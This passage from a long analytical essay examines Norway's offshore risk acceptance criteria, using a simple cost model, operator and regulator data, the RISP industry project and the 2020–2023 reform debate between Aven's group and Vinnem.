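Without safety spending, the probability would be p₀. The constant k determines how quickly spending reduces it. For example, if 1/k is $10 million a year, every extra $10 million of yearly spending divides the probability by about 2.7, and every extra $6.9 million halves it. Each further reduction of the same absolute size therefore costs more than the last.

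To find the minimum, take the derivative with respect to x and set it to zero:

1 − kpL = 0, so p* = 1/(kL)

The company stops when another dollar of safety spending saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. If the disaster would cost the company $20 billion, it chooses

p* = $10 million ÷ $20 billion = 5 × 10⁻⁴

or one in 2,000 per year. If the total loss to society, including the company, is $100 billion, the best choice for society is

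p* = $10 million ÷ $100 billion = 10⁻⁴

or one in 10,000 per year.

| | Company's choice | Best choice for society |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of disaster | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Expected yearly loss to the company | $10 million | $2 million |
| Expected yearly loss to society, including the company | $50 million | $10 million |
| Extra safety spending per year | none | $16 million |

Moving from the company's choice to society's would cost $16 million a year and prevent $40 million in expected losses. But the company would receive only $8 million of that saving, leaving it about $8 million a year worse off. It can therefore take safety seriously, calculate correctly and still choose five times the risk that is best for society. The ratio of the two probabilities equals the ratio of the two losses, whatever the value of k.

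The model also shows how the two arguments are related. If the company had to set its own limit, it could choose 10⁻³, which would not affect its decision. The limit would be weak because the company gains nothing from a stricter one, and this would matter because the company's own choice, 5 × 10⁻⁴, is too risky for society. If the company bore the full $100 billion, it might still set a limit of 10⁻³, but it would choose a probability of 10⁻⁴ anyway.

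The state could therefore try to make the company pay for the harm instead of setting a limit. In the model, a fully liable company would reduce the risk without being told to. In reality, a company cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover, and some harm is hard to express in money. But a company that fears bankruptcy may spend more on safety than one that only minimises its expected costs. Liability and caution can narrow the gap but not close it completely.

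ALARP could close it too. Suppose the company may reject a measure only if the cost exceeds g times the expected loss it prevents, where g is the gross disproportion factor. It must then continue spending until

p = 1/(gkL)

If g is 10 and the company counts only its own loss of $20 billion, the probability falls to 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the level that is best for society in the model, even without a strict limit. But if g is 1 and the company counts the same loss, the probability stays at 5 × 10⁻⁴, the level it would have chosen without ALARP. The company can then document a complete ALARP process that has not reduced the probability.

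Abrahamsen and colleagues ask how one can expect companies to pursue improvement actively when their interests differ from society's. If companies bear only part of the losses from accidents, they have too little reason to set strict risk acceptance criteria or to look for safety measures that would mainly benefit others. Removing the criteria, as Aven and Vinnem proposed, would not change these incentives.

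### Whether the state would choose a better limit

Abrahamsen and Aven argue that the state should write the acceptance criteria if Norway uses them. They do not argue that criteria are a good idea, so their argument is compatible with Aven's earlier proposal to do without them. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that the state would aim for what is best for society and know enough to find it.

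Abrahamsen and colleagues, including the two researchers who wrote the 2012 paper, later pointed out that the state would also be inclined to set weak limits. A regulator has to balance an ambitious limit against other considerations. If it cannot foresee which fields or designs a strict number would rule out, it will tend to choose a number that almost everyone can meet. The British limit for workers, for example, rarely has any effect.

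The regulator also knows less than the operator about what safety measures would cost on a particular platform. Adding an old platform to the toy model shows why this matters. Safety measures are harder to install there, so 1/k is $50 million a year instead of $10 million. The losses from a disaster are the same as before.

| | New platform | Old platform |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's own choice | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻³ |
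| Best choice for society | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |

If the state sets a limit of 10⁻⁴ for both platforms, that limit is right for the new one. On the old platform, reducing the probability from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁴ costs an extra $80 million a year but prevents only $40 million in expected losses. The state could ask the operator for its real costs and set a separate limit for each platform, but the operator would have an incentive to exaggerate them.

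If the state instead sets a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁴ for both platforms, the new platform stays at the level its operator had already chosen, which is five times the best level for society. On the old platform, the limit reduces the probability from 2.5 × 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻⁴. This costs about $80 million a year and prevents $200 million in expected losses.

A cautious state limit can thus do a lot of good on the most dangerous platforms, even if it changes nothing on the others. A limit set by the old platform's operator would not have achieved this, because the operator would have chosen 2.5 × 10⁻³ or higher. The new platform would still need a properly enforced ALARP test, or a regulator with enough information to set a stricter limit for it.

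The calculation treats a higher risk on the old platform as best for society simply because safety costs more there. Workers there could object that their lives are worth as much as those of workers on the new platform. If the state agrees, it may choose the stricter limit for both platforms, even though the extra safety costs more than its calculated benefit.

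## What happened when companies used their own limits, 2001 to 2021

Norwegian operators behaved much as the theory of weak limits predicts. Almost all of them chose the same limit for the risk to their crews, kept it for more than 20 years and rarely had to change a design because of it. It is harder to establish whether this harmed anyone, because nobody has compared similar projects with and without such limits.

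Most of the evidence comes from two reports to the regulator. In 2020, Abrahamsen and colleagues described how companies used criteria in each phase of a platform's life. They relied largely on their own experience as researchers and consultants. In 2021, Vinnem added the companies' actual limits and accident statistics. These authors know the industry well, but several had already taken positions on the criteria. Neither report gives the number of decisions that a limit changed.

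### The same limit for 20 years

Nearly all operators on the Norwegian shelf require an average FAR below 10 for everyone on board a production platform. For the most exposed group, most companies use a limit of 20, and one uses 25. According to Vinnem, all companies had kept their limit for everyone on board unchanged for more than 20 years.

In 2020, people worked 27.8 million hours on production platforms. They also spend their free time on board, so they were exposed to the platforms' risks for about 55.5 million hours. At the limit, this would mean

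10 × 55.5 million ÷ 100 million ≈ 5.6 deaths a year

Vinnem converts the limit into about one death every other year, but that corresponds to a FAR of 1. The limit is ten times that, and would allow about 111 deaths over 20 years with the same hours.

The actual numbers were far lower:

| | 1981–2000 | 2001–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Production platforms | 13 deaths | 2 fatal accidents |
| Mobile rigs | 10 deaths | 3 deaths |

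Vinnem concludes from fatal accident statistics that the risk fell by a factor of almost ten. The counts themselves fell by less, by a factor of about six on production platforms and three on mobile rigs. The risk per hour fell by more than the counts if people worked more hours in the second period, but Vinnem does not give the hours for the first.

Such counts are also a poor measure of disaster risk. The first period begins just after the *Alexander L. Kielland* capsized, and starting it a year earlier would add 123 deaths. By 2021, no major accident had killed anyone on a Norwegian installation for more than 35 years, but that is too short a time to measure the frequency of an event that may happen once in a century.

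A better estimate includes the major accidents that could have happened. Vinnem cites a 2020 book he wrote with Willy Røed, which used data up to 2017 to predict a FAR of just over 1 for production platforms and just over 2 for mobile rigs. So the risk on an average production platform could rise almost tenfold before it reached the usual limit. This gap between limit and risk is better documented than the tenfold fall over time.

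Companies could have lowered their limits as their platforms became safer. Vinnem assumes that they wanted to keep their flexibility in case a future design protected people less well than today's platforms. Abrahamsen and colleagues add that companies typically base the limit on past practice. An operator that copies its previous limit does not have to explain a new one to its partners or employees.

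The limits for oil spills seem to have followed the same pattern. Vinnem argues that companies should want stricter limits in the Barents Sea, because a large spill there could lead politicians to restrict or close the whole industry, but the companies had not proposed any. The regulator's data did not show lower environmental risk in the north than in the North Sea, and environmental risk had not fallen as clearly as the risk to people.

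### Which limits influence a design

The limits on risk to personnel have very little influence on design decisions, according to Abrahamsen and colleagues. Companies formally apply them during engineering, but have often set them so high that the calculated risk never exceeds them. Most choices that affect major accident risk follow from codes and standards.

Criteria matter even less in early planning and during operation. In the first feasibility studies, companies look mainly at the amount of oil and gas, the infrastructure and the cost, and assume they can deal with major accident risk whatever they choose. When they select a concept, they usually compare the risks in words. During operation, they often use a risk matrix, a coloured grid of probability and consequence. A considerable share of gas and oil leaks on the Norwegian shelf happens during maintenance and testing, and a FAR calculated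 years earlier is little help to a technician doing that work.

Of the limits used in decisions that depend on risk analysis, the state's 10⁻⁴ criterion for losing a main safety function affects design the most, and much more than the companies' own criteria. Vinnem calls it the strictest criterion in practice for new production platforms, and notes that it protects people indirectly, because most accidents that kill many people involve the loss of such a function. Fixed technical requirements, such as those for free-fall lifeboats and fire water, also limit the harm that the companies' lax criteria could do.

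The criterion is especially important for explosions. Designers can often make a platform withstand the worst process fire possible when the shutdown systems work. But in some areas no practical design can withstand every physically possible explosion, so designers use the 10⁻⁴ criterion to decide which explosions the platform does not have to withstand. Engineers estimate the probabilities of explosions with computer models based on experiments, whereas they have much more direct data for waves.

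Safety engineers can also use the criterion to argue for a safer design before anyone has calculated the risk. The contractor that designs a platform wants to finish on time and within budget, and its involvement often ends before production starts. A cheaper layout may therefore suit the project but be worse for the people who will work on the platform. In the experience of Abrahamsen and colleagues, safety engineers respond by warning that a less robust design might exceed the 10⁻⁴ limit in the later explosion analysis. Nobody wants to redo the design at that stage, so the warning can lead to a safer choice even if the analysis comes too late to help.

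Fløttum described similar effects at a seminar on acceptance criteria in 2021. Early in a project, the criterion can determine whether a platform needs a protected escape tunnel or a different concept. Later it sets the explosion loads that walls and equipment must withstand, and determines which expensive measures the project must include. Fløttum also tentatively suggested that the criterion might counteract cost cutting, which had become part of project planning after the oil price fell in 2014.

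This is the best evidence for fixed limits, but it mostly concerns the limit the state chose. Fløttum's talk dealt almost entirely with main safety functions, and the engineers' warning works because the calculated result could plausibly exceed 10⁻⁴. A warning about a FAR limit of 10 would persuade few project managers if similar platforms had a FAR of about 1. Fløttum also said that much of the useful advice from risk analysis, such as how to improve escape routes, does not depend on a criterion.

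### Why ALARP measures come too late

If the limits are easy to meet, the duty to reduce risk further has to do most of the work. Abrahamsen and colleagues describe how the order of events in many projects makes this difficult:

1. The designers make what they consider good choices and settle on a design.
2. Analysts calculate the risk and compare it with the limits.
3. The design meets the limits, so the company begins to look for further measures under ALARP.
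4. The measures would require changes to a finished design, and the company rejects them as too expensive.

Suppose a fire wall would prevent 0.2 expected deaths over a platform's life. While the layout exists only as a drawing, the wall costs 5 million kroner, or 25 million per death prevented. After the designers have placed the pipes and cables, it costs 60 million, or 300 million per death prevented. An operator that values preventing a death at 50 million kroner should build the early wall even under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The late wall costs six times its calculated benefit, so the operator may be able to call the cost significantly disproportionate. The wall protects the same number of people either way, and the company's own timing accounts for 55 million of the 60 million kroner.

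The organisation of the work adds to the delay. Consultants usually do the risk analysis, while an engineering contractor designs the platform. The consultants send their results to the contractor for approval, and the contractor sends them on to the operator. By the time everyone has approved the results, the designers may already have made the decisions that the analysis was supposed to inform.

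Some companies used ALARP, which is meant to reduce risk, to remove protection. Vinnem reports that a 2006 review for the regulator found companies practising "negative ALARP", in which they used cost-benefit analysis to justify not following an accepted practice.

Practice may also be better than it appears in the paperwork. In many projects, designers compare several solutions and choose the safest without calling this ALARP, although Abrahamsen and colleagues consider such comparisons a central part of the principle. They also report that more projects had begun to include risk analysts in the design team, and that both the analysts and the project managers found this more useful. The rules did not prevent companies from doing this earlier, so the delay is partly a project management problem, which companies could solve without changing their limits.

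### How the number of risers can decide

Even the limit that does affect design can obscure the choice managers are making. Abrahamsen and colleagues illustrate this with a platform's risers. If one leaks and the oil or gas burns on the sea, the fire can spread to other risers and stop some of the crew from reaching the lifeboats in time. The company must decide whether to cover the risers with passive fire protection, a heat-resistant coating that works without pumps or power.

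Suppose analysts estimate that each riser adds 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per year to the frequency of losing a main safety function. Six risers then give

6 × 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ = 9 × 10⁻⁵

which is below 10⁻⁴, so the platform passes without fire protection. Seven risers give

7 × 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.05 × 10⁻⁴

and the platform fails. The company has in effect adopted the rule that six unprotected risers are acceptable and seven are not.

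More risers do mean more risk, and any fixed limit has to draw a line somewhere. But the position of this line depends on a frequency that nobody knows precisely:

| Frequency per riser | Six risers | Seven risers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ (pass) | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ (pass) |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ (pass) | 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ (fail) |
| 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.02 × 10⁻⁴ (fail) | 1.19 × 10⁻⁴ (fail) |

Reducing the estimate by about 7% lets the platform with seven risers pass, and raising it by about 13% makes the platform with six fail. Estimates of accident frequency can easily be wrong by much more than this, so an analyst who chooses between two sets of leak data may unintentionally decide whether the crew gets fire protection.

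The manager who receives the report usually sees only whether the total frequency is above or below 10⁻⁴. According to Abrahamsen and colleagues, the manager should instead consider whether to accept that a fire could spread between risers and cut people off from the lifeboats. If the company accepts this for some platforms, the manager should also consider whether the number of risers is a sensible basis for the decision. Many managers cannot follow the calculation well enough to see these questions, and rely on the analysts to judge what is acceptable.

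An analyst working under the limit could still put the rule about six and seven risers on the first page of the report, together with the cost of the coating. The duty to reduce risk further also applies to the platform with six risers, but a result just below 10⁻⁴ makes it easy to stop looking for reductions.

### The industry's simplified method

The operators recognised many of these problems themselves. In 2015, a project run by the industry association now called Offshore Norge reviewed whether risk analyses were fit for purpose. It concluded that the models had become so detailed that they needed information nobody had when companies had to make the important decisions. Analysts also studied each platform almost from scratch, although the industry had decades of experience with similar ones. Companies therefore paid for extensive calculations that mainly confirmed decisions they had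 already made.

Participants in the project could look for solutions outside the existing regulations. The project recommended that companies stop checking detailed calculations against limits such as a FAR value or 10⁻⁴, but it recognised that criteria had given the industry clear answers about what was good enough.

Seven operators, including Equinor and ConocoPhillips, then paid for a follow-up joint industry project called RISP, or "risk informed decision support in development projects". Samdal (2023), in *JIP*, collects its reports, most of them from 2019. RISP replaces much of the calculation with ready-made models for familiar designs, like those the 2024 edition of Z-013 allows. A project team first holds workshops to identify the hazards and anything unusual about the platform. It then checks whether each area lies within a model's "validity envelope", the conditions under which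 the model applies. If it does, the model gives the accidents and loads the area must withstand; otherwise, the team needs a more detailed analysis.

The envelope applies separately to each hazard and area. A team might use the standard fire model for a conventional process area but need a special study of explosions there because ventilation is poor. The technology must be proven, and the team must understand what could cause accidents and what their consequences would be.

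The RISP model removes the arbitrary step between six and seven risers. It treats an ignited leak from any riser as an accident that the platform must withstand. The main structure and the shelter area must survive, and everyone on board must have a place in a lifeboat from 15 minutes after the fire starts until the evacuation is over. The default time for evacuation is 60 minutes. Designers can take account of valves that limit how much a riser can release, but they must include the scenario even if the platform has only six risers.

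The standard answers still rely on probabilities and contain many of the same judgements that analysts used to make for each platform. The model for process fires requires escape routes and shelter areas to withstand fires fed by up to 30 kilograms of oil or gas a second. RISP estimates the frequency of larger initial fires in a big process module at 0.7 × 10⁻⁴ per year, just below the state's limit. It puts the frequency of a falling crane boom at no more than 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, so the platform need not be designed to withstand one, but the team should still consider it under ALARP.

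RISP also relies on earlier compliance with the 10⁻⁴ criterion. The reasoning is that if existing platforms met the criterion, a sufficiently similar new one will too, so the project does not have to calculate the frequency again. But if the old calculations underestimated a hazard, the assessment of every platform that follows the model may have the same error, whereas separate analyses might not all make it.

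The project acknowledged that its work was unfinished. Samdal reports that it had only partly documented the basis for the models and had not recorded disagreements among experts. It had no agreed way to keep the models up to date, and the main report recommended further work to document that they met the 10⁻⁴ criterion. The models focused more on surviving accidents than on preventing them. The project had postponed its discussions with the unions, so the people most exposed to the risk had little part in writing the standard answers.

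Vinnem objects that RISP makes "good enough" the goal. Its models are designed to provide at least the level of safety that current practice does, while the law requires companies to keep improving. The project's leaders told Vinnem that improvement got no less attention in RISP than in traditional analyses, but partly conceded that it got too little in traditional analyses. Vinnem thinks traditional analyses have one advantage, which is that they usually end with proposals for reducing risk. That advantage is small if the proposals arrive after the design is fixed.

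RISP does not require a full risk analysis of the finished platform, but people with project experience told RISP that verification at this stage helped to keep attention on safety throughout the project. This supports what Abrahamsen and colleagues report about engineers and the 10⁻⁴ criterion. The main report therefore recommended checking at the end that the platform met all the safety conditions the design depended on.

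### The official reviews of 2013 and 2019

The industry was trying to rely less on numerical limits, but in 2013 a government-appointed expert group had recommended changing the regulations to put considerably more weight on how companies used acceptance criteria, risk analyses and measures to reduce risk. The group, which reviewed offshore safety regulation for the Ministry of Labour, noted that neither the regulations nor the regulator's practice provided for explicit approval of risk analyses. Vinnem, who was a member, quotes its description of major accident risk as a possible "Achilles heel" of the Norwegian system.

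This recommendation is compatible with the finding that companies paid too much attention to their criteria, because companies can spend a lot of effort checking whether they meet a limit while nobody asks whether the limit is any good. Vinnem writes that no one had raised the growing gap between the limits and the actual risk. According to Vinnem, the regulator took its first concrete step on this point only when it obtained the 2020 evaluation, although it had worked on other parts of risk management in the meantime.

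Vinnem had also examined the regulator's statements on the development plans for two fields. Both statements were very short and did not mention uncertainties in the chosen concepts. Some of these uncertainties later proved important. The regulator may have raised them privately with the companies. If it did not, it missed an opportunity to question the assumptions behind the risk analysis while the companies could still change the design.

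The Office of the Auditor General (2019) examined the regulator's supervision as a whole between 2013 and 2017, but its findings matter for any system in which companies check their own compliance. In several cases, companies told the regulator in writing that they had corrected breaches when they had not, and the regulator did not verify the claims. The regulator used no coercive fines or penalties for violations in that period, but the auditors found that it generally followed up incidents and reports of concern well.

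Their most serious example was Goliat, a platform operated by Eni. The regulator repeatedly found problems with the control of ignition sources, such as electrical equipment that could ignite a gas leak. It nevertheless gave its consent in January 2016 for Eni to start using the platform, after Eni claimed to have corrected the problems. The regulator did not order Eni to stop production until autumn 2017, after again finding that the company did not control ignition sources properly.

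Such a failure can invalidate a risk calculation. Suppose analysts estimate that gas leaks large enough to threaten an escape route occur 8 × 10⁻⁴ times per year, and assume that one in ten ignites. The frequency of such fires is then 8 × 10⁻⁵ per year, which meets the state's criterion. If poor control of ignition sources doubles the chance of ignition, the frequency rises to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ and the platform no longer meets the criterion. The analysis still gives the lower figure until someone inspects the equipment and corrects the assumption. A stricter limit would not have helped on Goliat unless the regulator had also checked the platform.

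The audit also found that five serious incidents involving Equinor between 2004 and 2016 shared many underlying causes, although the regulator had repeatedly ordered the company to learn from them. Equinor was responsible for more than 70% of Norwegian petroleum activity, so weak follow-up of this one company could affect most of the people the system was supposed to protect.

### What the fall in risk proves

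Risk fell over several decades while the companies' limits stayed the same. Defenders of the system can point out that lax limits evidently did not prevent improvement. Critics can answer that the limits cannot have caused it, because they never changed and rarely affected a decision. Both can be right if the limits had no effect on risk.

The trend cannot show how much safer the platforms might have become if analysts had spent less time checking the limits. It also cannot separate the effect of the companies' criteria from the effects of the 10⁻⁴ criterion, better technology, technical standards or lessons from accidents. According to Vinnem, Britain's offshore industry also became much safer after Piper Alpha, with limits published by its regulator. The average FAR across the countries that report to an international group of offshore regulators was closer to 1 than to 10 between 2007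 and 2017, so low risk is compatible with several ways of setting limits.

Studies of individual decisions would provide more useful evidence. Researchers could compare early and final designs and record whether the FAR limit, the 10⁻⁴ criterion, a technical standard or an ALARP assessment led to each change. They could also follow a company that lowered its FAR limit and see whether its designs changed. Without such studies, the best available evidence is the experience of people who work on these projects, which suggests that the companies' own limits for personnel rarely affect designs.

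The latest figures are also inconclusive. In its results for 2025, Havtil reports no fatal accidents on the Norwegian shelf. There were 34 near misses with the potential to become a major accident, not counting helicopter incidents, and their number had been stable since 2013. Havtil's annual report records that a worker died during a lifting operation at Equinor's onshore plant at Mongstad in September 2025. According to the union NITO, a 2026 report by employers, unions and authorities found a high and stable level of safety offshore but growing concern among employees.

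The regulator also combines near misses into an overall indicator for major accidents, adjusted for working hours and set at 100 for 2005. In presenting the 2025 results, Havtil (2026) cautions that the indicator does not measure risk directly. A fall suggests that companies have become better at controlling factors that affect risk. The indicator is not a FAR, so it cannot be compared with the companies' limit of 10.

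The number of near misses has not improved since 2013, which fits Vinnem's claim that a "good enough" attitude has gradually replaced continuous improvement. This does not prove the claim, because the easiest improvements may already have been made and a raw count does not account for changes in activity. Vinnem attributes the change in attitude to changes in the industry. Until the early 2000s, a few large companies with long experience in Norway ran the production platforms and were fairly willing to pay for safety. From 2005, a tax refund for exploration attracted smaller operators that were more concerned with costs, and the fall in the oil price in 2014 made the older companies more cautious about spending too.

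If Vinnem is right, the past may be a poor guide to how much the limits matter, because a lax limit would do little to stop a company from removing protection to save money.

Unmanned platforms could provide such a test. Companies want to equip them with few safety systems because people visit them only a few times a year. Suppose the FAR during visits is 100. A technician who spends 100 hours a year on the platform has a yearly risk of death of

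100 × 100 ÷ 10⁸ = 10⁻⁴

or one in 10,000, which looks modest. But a technician who travels between such platforms and spends 1,500 hours a year on them has a risk of 1.5 × 10⁻³, above Britain's upper limit for workers. A company that applies the usual FAR limit of 20 for exposed groups to the visits would have to reject the design in both cases, because the FAR measures risk per hour. If it instead set a limit of one in 1,000 per year and assumed that each technician made only a few visits, the same design would pass.

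## The regulator reconsiders the rule, 2020 to 2026

In 2020 the Norwegian regulator commissioned an evaluation of whether it should give companies' risk acceptance criteria less weight, adjust them or stop requiring them. By the end of 2023 it had three reports and four options, but the experts still disagreed. As of 2026, operators must still set their own criteria.

### Why the regulator asked

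The regulator gave its reasons in the brief for the evaluation by Abrahamsen and colleagues. It said that many risk analyses compared their results with limits that were clearly met, and it called this "trivial" verification. It doubted that this helped the industry to lead the world in health, safety and the environment, as the Storting wants, or to keep reducing risk, as the regulations require.

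In 2015 the regulator defined risk as consequences with associated uncertainty, which also fitted poorly with upper limits on a probability or an expected number of deaths. Abrahamsen and colleagues suspect that when Norway introduced the criteria, people had too much faith in risk as an objective quantity. If a calculated risk is a judgement based on particular data and assumptions, a result below the limit is weaker evidence of safety. For example, if analysts overlook a way for fire to reach an escape route, they leave it out of the calculation, so it cannot raise the result above the limit.

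Abrahamsen and colleagues also describe a study of 16 incidents on the Norwegian shelf between 2008 and 2015 that could have become major accidents. In these incidents, 53 barriers (safeguards against an accident or its effects) did not work as intended. For 39 of them, the risk assessments had identified the possible failure, but people had judged the risk low enough to continue. The other 14 failures surprised those involved, although colleagues elsewhere in the organisation knew how important the barriers were. All 53 failures were of kinds the industry already knew about.

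The study only partly supports a greater emphasis on uncertainty. In about three quarters of the failures, people knew of the danger and accepted it, so the main problem was their judgement of a known risk. In the rest, the organisation had the knowledge but the people doing the work did not, and a calculated probability would not have revealed this gap.

Abrahamsen and colleagues expected surprises to become more likely as companies connected control systems to the internet and put more processing equipment on the seabed. In one case, malware spread from an employee's laptop to a rig's control systems, including those for the blowout preventer, which seals a well in an emergency. In the seminar slides *Fremtidens regelverk uten risikoakseptkriterier?* ("Future regulations without risk acceptance criteria?"), Aven, Abrahamsen and colleagues (2021) also ask how to set performance requirements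 for autonomous systems that learn.

### Matching the criterion to the knowledge

Abrahamsen and colleagues argued that the right kind of criterion depends on the strength of knowledge behind the analysis, and they did not reject all numerical limits. Gerhard Ersdal, who worked for the regulator, added a practical test in *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria?* by asking whether different teams of analysts would get the same result.

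| Strength of knowledge | Ersdal's test | Example | Suitable basis for decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Teams agree even if they choose their own methods and data | A familiar type of platform in a familiar area, within its design life | Design rules and good practice |
| Medium | Teams agree only if someone prescribes the methods and data | A floating wind farm or a development in a new area | Numerical limits, together with qualitative judgement |
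| Weak | The analysis gives only insight and a way to compare alternatives | A prototype or an unproven method | Qualitative judgement, caution and robustness |

Ersdal also allows numerical limits where knowledge is strong. Abrahamsen and colleagues see less need for such limits in those cases, because experience already shows which designs are safe enough. A company would still need a qualitative analysis to check that a system it regards as standard really is.

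Suppose three teams calculate how often a familiar type of platform will lose an escape route, and get 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ per year. All three results meet the state's limit of 10⁻⁴. For a new type of platform, the teams get 0.2, 0.9 and 4 × 10⁻⁴, so whether it passes depends on which team the company hires. The regulator could prescribe a method under which all three teams get 0.9 × 10⁻⁴, but they would know no more about the platform than before.

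When knowledge is weak, the company should try to improve it and choose a robust design that can withstand and recover from failures nobody predicted. Abrahamsen and colleagues consider numerical limits indefensible here. The company would instead have to meet a qualitative criterion, such as a risk no higher than the industry's established level.

They also suggest a less rigid way to use numbers, in which a limit determines who makes the decision:

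- If the result is clearly within the limit, a lower-level manager can accept the risk.
- If the result exceeds the limit, or meets it on weak knowledge, senior management must decide.
- Cases in between go to middle management.

Letting senior managers override a risk limit would serve the original aim of the 1991 rule, which was to involve them in deciding how much risk to accept. But the limit would then no longer guarantee workers a minimum level of safety.

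Vinnem thinks the objection to using numbers for new technology is too simple. New designs often combine familiar components for which failure data exist, and companies usually test new technology before using it. Analysts can also make cautious assumptions or require a wider margin below the limit. When they compare two designs, the uncertainties that affect both equally cancel out.

Abrahamsen and colleagues worry that in complex systems the danger comes from how components interact, and component data help less if that is so. But the two sides differ less in practice than they seem to. Aven's own method also requires a wider margin when knowledge is weaker, because it treats a result as unacceptable if the margin is small and the knowledge is not strong.

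It can also be hard to decide how strong the knowledge is. Ersdal lists life extension, the use of a platform beyond its planned lifetime, under both medium and weak knowledge. A company could describe its knowledge as weak to avoid a numerical limit, or call its design standard to avoid a broader assessment, so someone outside the project would need to check the choice.

### The four options

The 2020 evaluation described three possible regimes. Vinnem added a stricter one in 2021, in a report by his consultancy, Preventor. According to Havtil, Preventor produced the report on its own initiative.

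| Option | Who sets limits | Main further requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Principles only | Companies, if they want to | Risk management that follows general principles |
| A few state limits | The state, for selected risks | The same principles, possibly with ALARP and a duty to withstand specified accidents |
| Today's rule with reasons | Companies, alongside the state's 10⁻⁴ criterion | A justification for each criterion, and ALARP |
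| Tightening limits | Companies, at a level the state specifies | Stricter limits over time, approval in the development plan, and better ALARP documentation |

Under the principles-only option, companies would have to make their designs robust, maintain a minimum level of safety, keep reducing risk and use risk analyses to understand what could go wrong. They would argue that a platform is safe enough by comparing it with standards, established practice and available technology. Inspectors would examine how each company manages risk. A company could keep its FAR limit of 10, but the regulator could no longer require it to set another limit for an exposed group. The option could include or omit ALARP as a legal requirement.

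Having a few state limits could mean either of two very different reforms. The state could keep the 10⁻⁴ criterion and abolish the operators' duty to set other limits, which would leave no required limit on the risk of death. Or it could add its own limits for workers, neighbours and the environment, which would bring Norwegian regulation closer to Britain's. The state could also require platforms to withstand "worst credible events". For a process fire, the worst credible event is the worst fire that one section of the plant could feed if the shutdown valves and other safety systems work as intended.

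Section 9 does not currently require companies to give reasons for their criteria. If it did, a company would have to explain which activities and kinds of harm its criteria cover, why it expresses them as it does and why it chose their level. It would also have to show that the criteria are consistent with each other, for example that a FAR limit of 10 fits the risk matrix it uses in daily operations. A company that has kept the same limit for 20 years could find the level difficult to justify, because it also has a duty of continuous improvement.

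Under Vinnem's stricter option, the operator would present its limits for construction and operation in the plan for development and operation, with its reasons for them and its principles for revising them. This plan is the only document the authorities approve when a company develops a field; later steps need only their consent. The regulator could specify the level as a number or link it to accident statistics. An operator that proposed too lax a limit would risk having the whole project turned down.

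Abrahamsen and colleagues ask how quickly such limits should tighten and on what basis. Suppose the FAR limit starts at 10 and falls by a fixed share r every year. After t years it is

R₀(t) = 10 × (1 − r)ᵗ

If r is 5%, the limit falls to 3.6 after 20 years and to 1 after 45. If r is 10%, it reaches 1 after about 22 years. Since the predicted FAR on production platforms is just over 1, either schedule would have little effect on an ordinary platform for a long time. The level the regulator approves at the start would matter more than the yearly reduction.

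### Aven's group and Vinnem

Abrahamsen and colleagues, the group around Terje Aven, called an improved version of today's regime the most interesting option in practice, though they did not recommend any single option. They warned that a larger change would take a long time and carry its own risks. But they also wrote that function-based regulation, which sets goals and lets companies choose the method, is strongly justified. In the group's view, a risk acceptance criterion is a method, so requiring one fits poorly with the rest of the system.

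The group also worries that criteria can make designs less robust. When engineers had little experience and limited means of analysis, they often chose very solid designs. Companies can now calculate risk in more detail, so they can argue that a cheaper design is good enough because its calculated risk is within the limit. Abrahamsen and colleagues ask whether anyone would build the Troll A platform as robustly today.

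Vinnem thinks the evaluation clearly favours dropping the requirement, and advises against dropping it. Vinnem and Aven once proposed the same change, but Vinnem now writes that the proposal suited an industry of a few large operators willing to pay for safety. The newer companies and the stronger focus on costs since 2014 have changed Vinnem's view. The general duties to improve continuously and reduce risk have had little influence in practice, according to Vinnem, and the evaluation does not explain why they would work better without limits.

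Vinnem also argues that a regulator enforcing general principles would have to judge each project separately, which would make its decisions less predictable and equal treatment harder. An inspector can easily disagree with a company's conclusion but may struggle to show where a broad argument goes wrong. Vinnem knows of a few decisions that companies probably made for economic reasons but presented as decisions about risk, and expects companies to have more opportunity to do this if the limits disappear.

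A government white paper in 2018 and the Auditor General's report in 2019 called for a firmer regulator. Vinnem also expects industry, politicians and the public to see the removal of the limits as a step towards a weaker one, however the regulator explains it.

Vinnem ranks the options as follows:

1. tightening limits
2. the present rules with stricter supervision
3. state limits for design only

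The second option differs somewhat from today's rule with reasons, because the regulator would leave the regulations unchanged and use its supervision to stop companies from keeping outdated limits. Vinnem thinks the regulator could do this within months, whereas new regulations would probably take years.

Despite the ranking, Vinnem advises against major changes before 2030. Temporary tax relief had encouraged companies to submit many development plans by the end of 2022, and these could be among the last new projects on the Norwegian shelf. Vinnem therefore suggests trying small adjustments first.

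The two sides agree that companies and society have different interests, that the companies' limits are weak and that ALARP often fails in practice. They disagree about what the regulator can rely on instead. Vinnem has the stronger case against relying on principles alone, because a company that neglects a general duty today has no obvious reason to take it more seriously once its limits are gone. The case for tightening limits is less secure because it requires a regulator willing to question companies' limits, and the regulator's brief statements on two earlier development plans give little reason to expect that.

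### Other views at the 2021 seminar

The regulator discussed the two reports with the industry at a seminar on 24 November 2021. Haugen, an adviser at the consultancy Safetec and a professor, doubted that evidence could settle the matter, because too many things affect offshore safety, nobody can run a large randomised trial of regulations, and other countries' systems differ too much from Norway's. Haugen concluded that the choice would probably depend more on belief than on facts.

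Haugen also pointed out that criteria can be useful without being necessary. Many of the weaknesses described in the 2020 evaluation concern risk management in general, so removing the criteria would not necessarily correct them. Haugen preferred to adjust the present regime and suggested using the industry's current level of risk as the limit. A company could exceed this limit only if it gave good reasons why it could not meet it. If similar platforms had a FAR of 1, a new platform with a FAR of 3 would need justification, although it would be well below today's usual limit of 10.

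This would tighten the limit as platforms became safer, without anyone having to choose a yearly reduction. The limit would also loosen if the industry became less safe, unless the regulator ruled that out.

Haugen offered another reason for caution as a hypothesis. Norway may have kept companies careful by awarding fewer new licences to those with poor safety records. If companies lose interest in new licences as the industry shrinks, this incentive will weaken, and clear limits may become more important.

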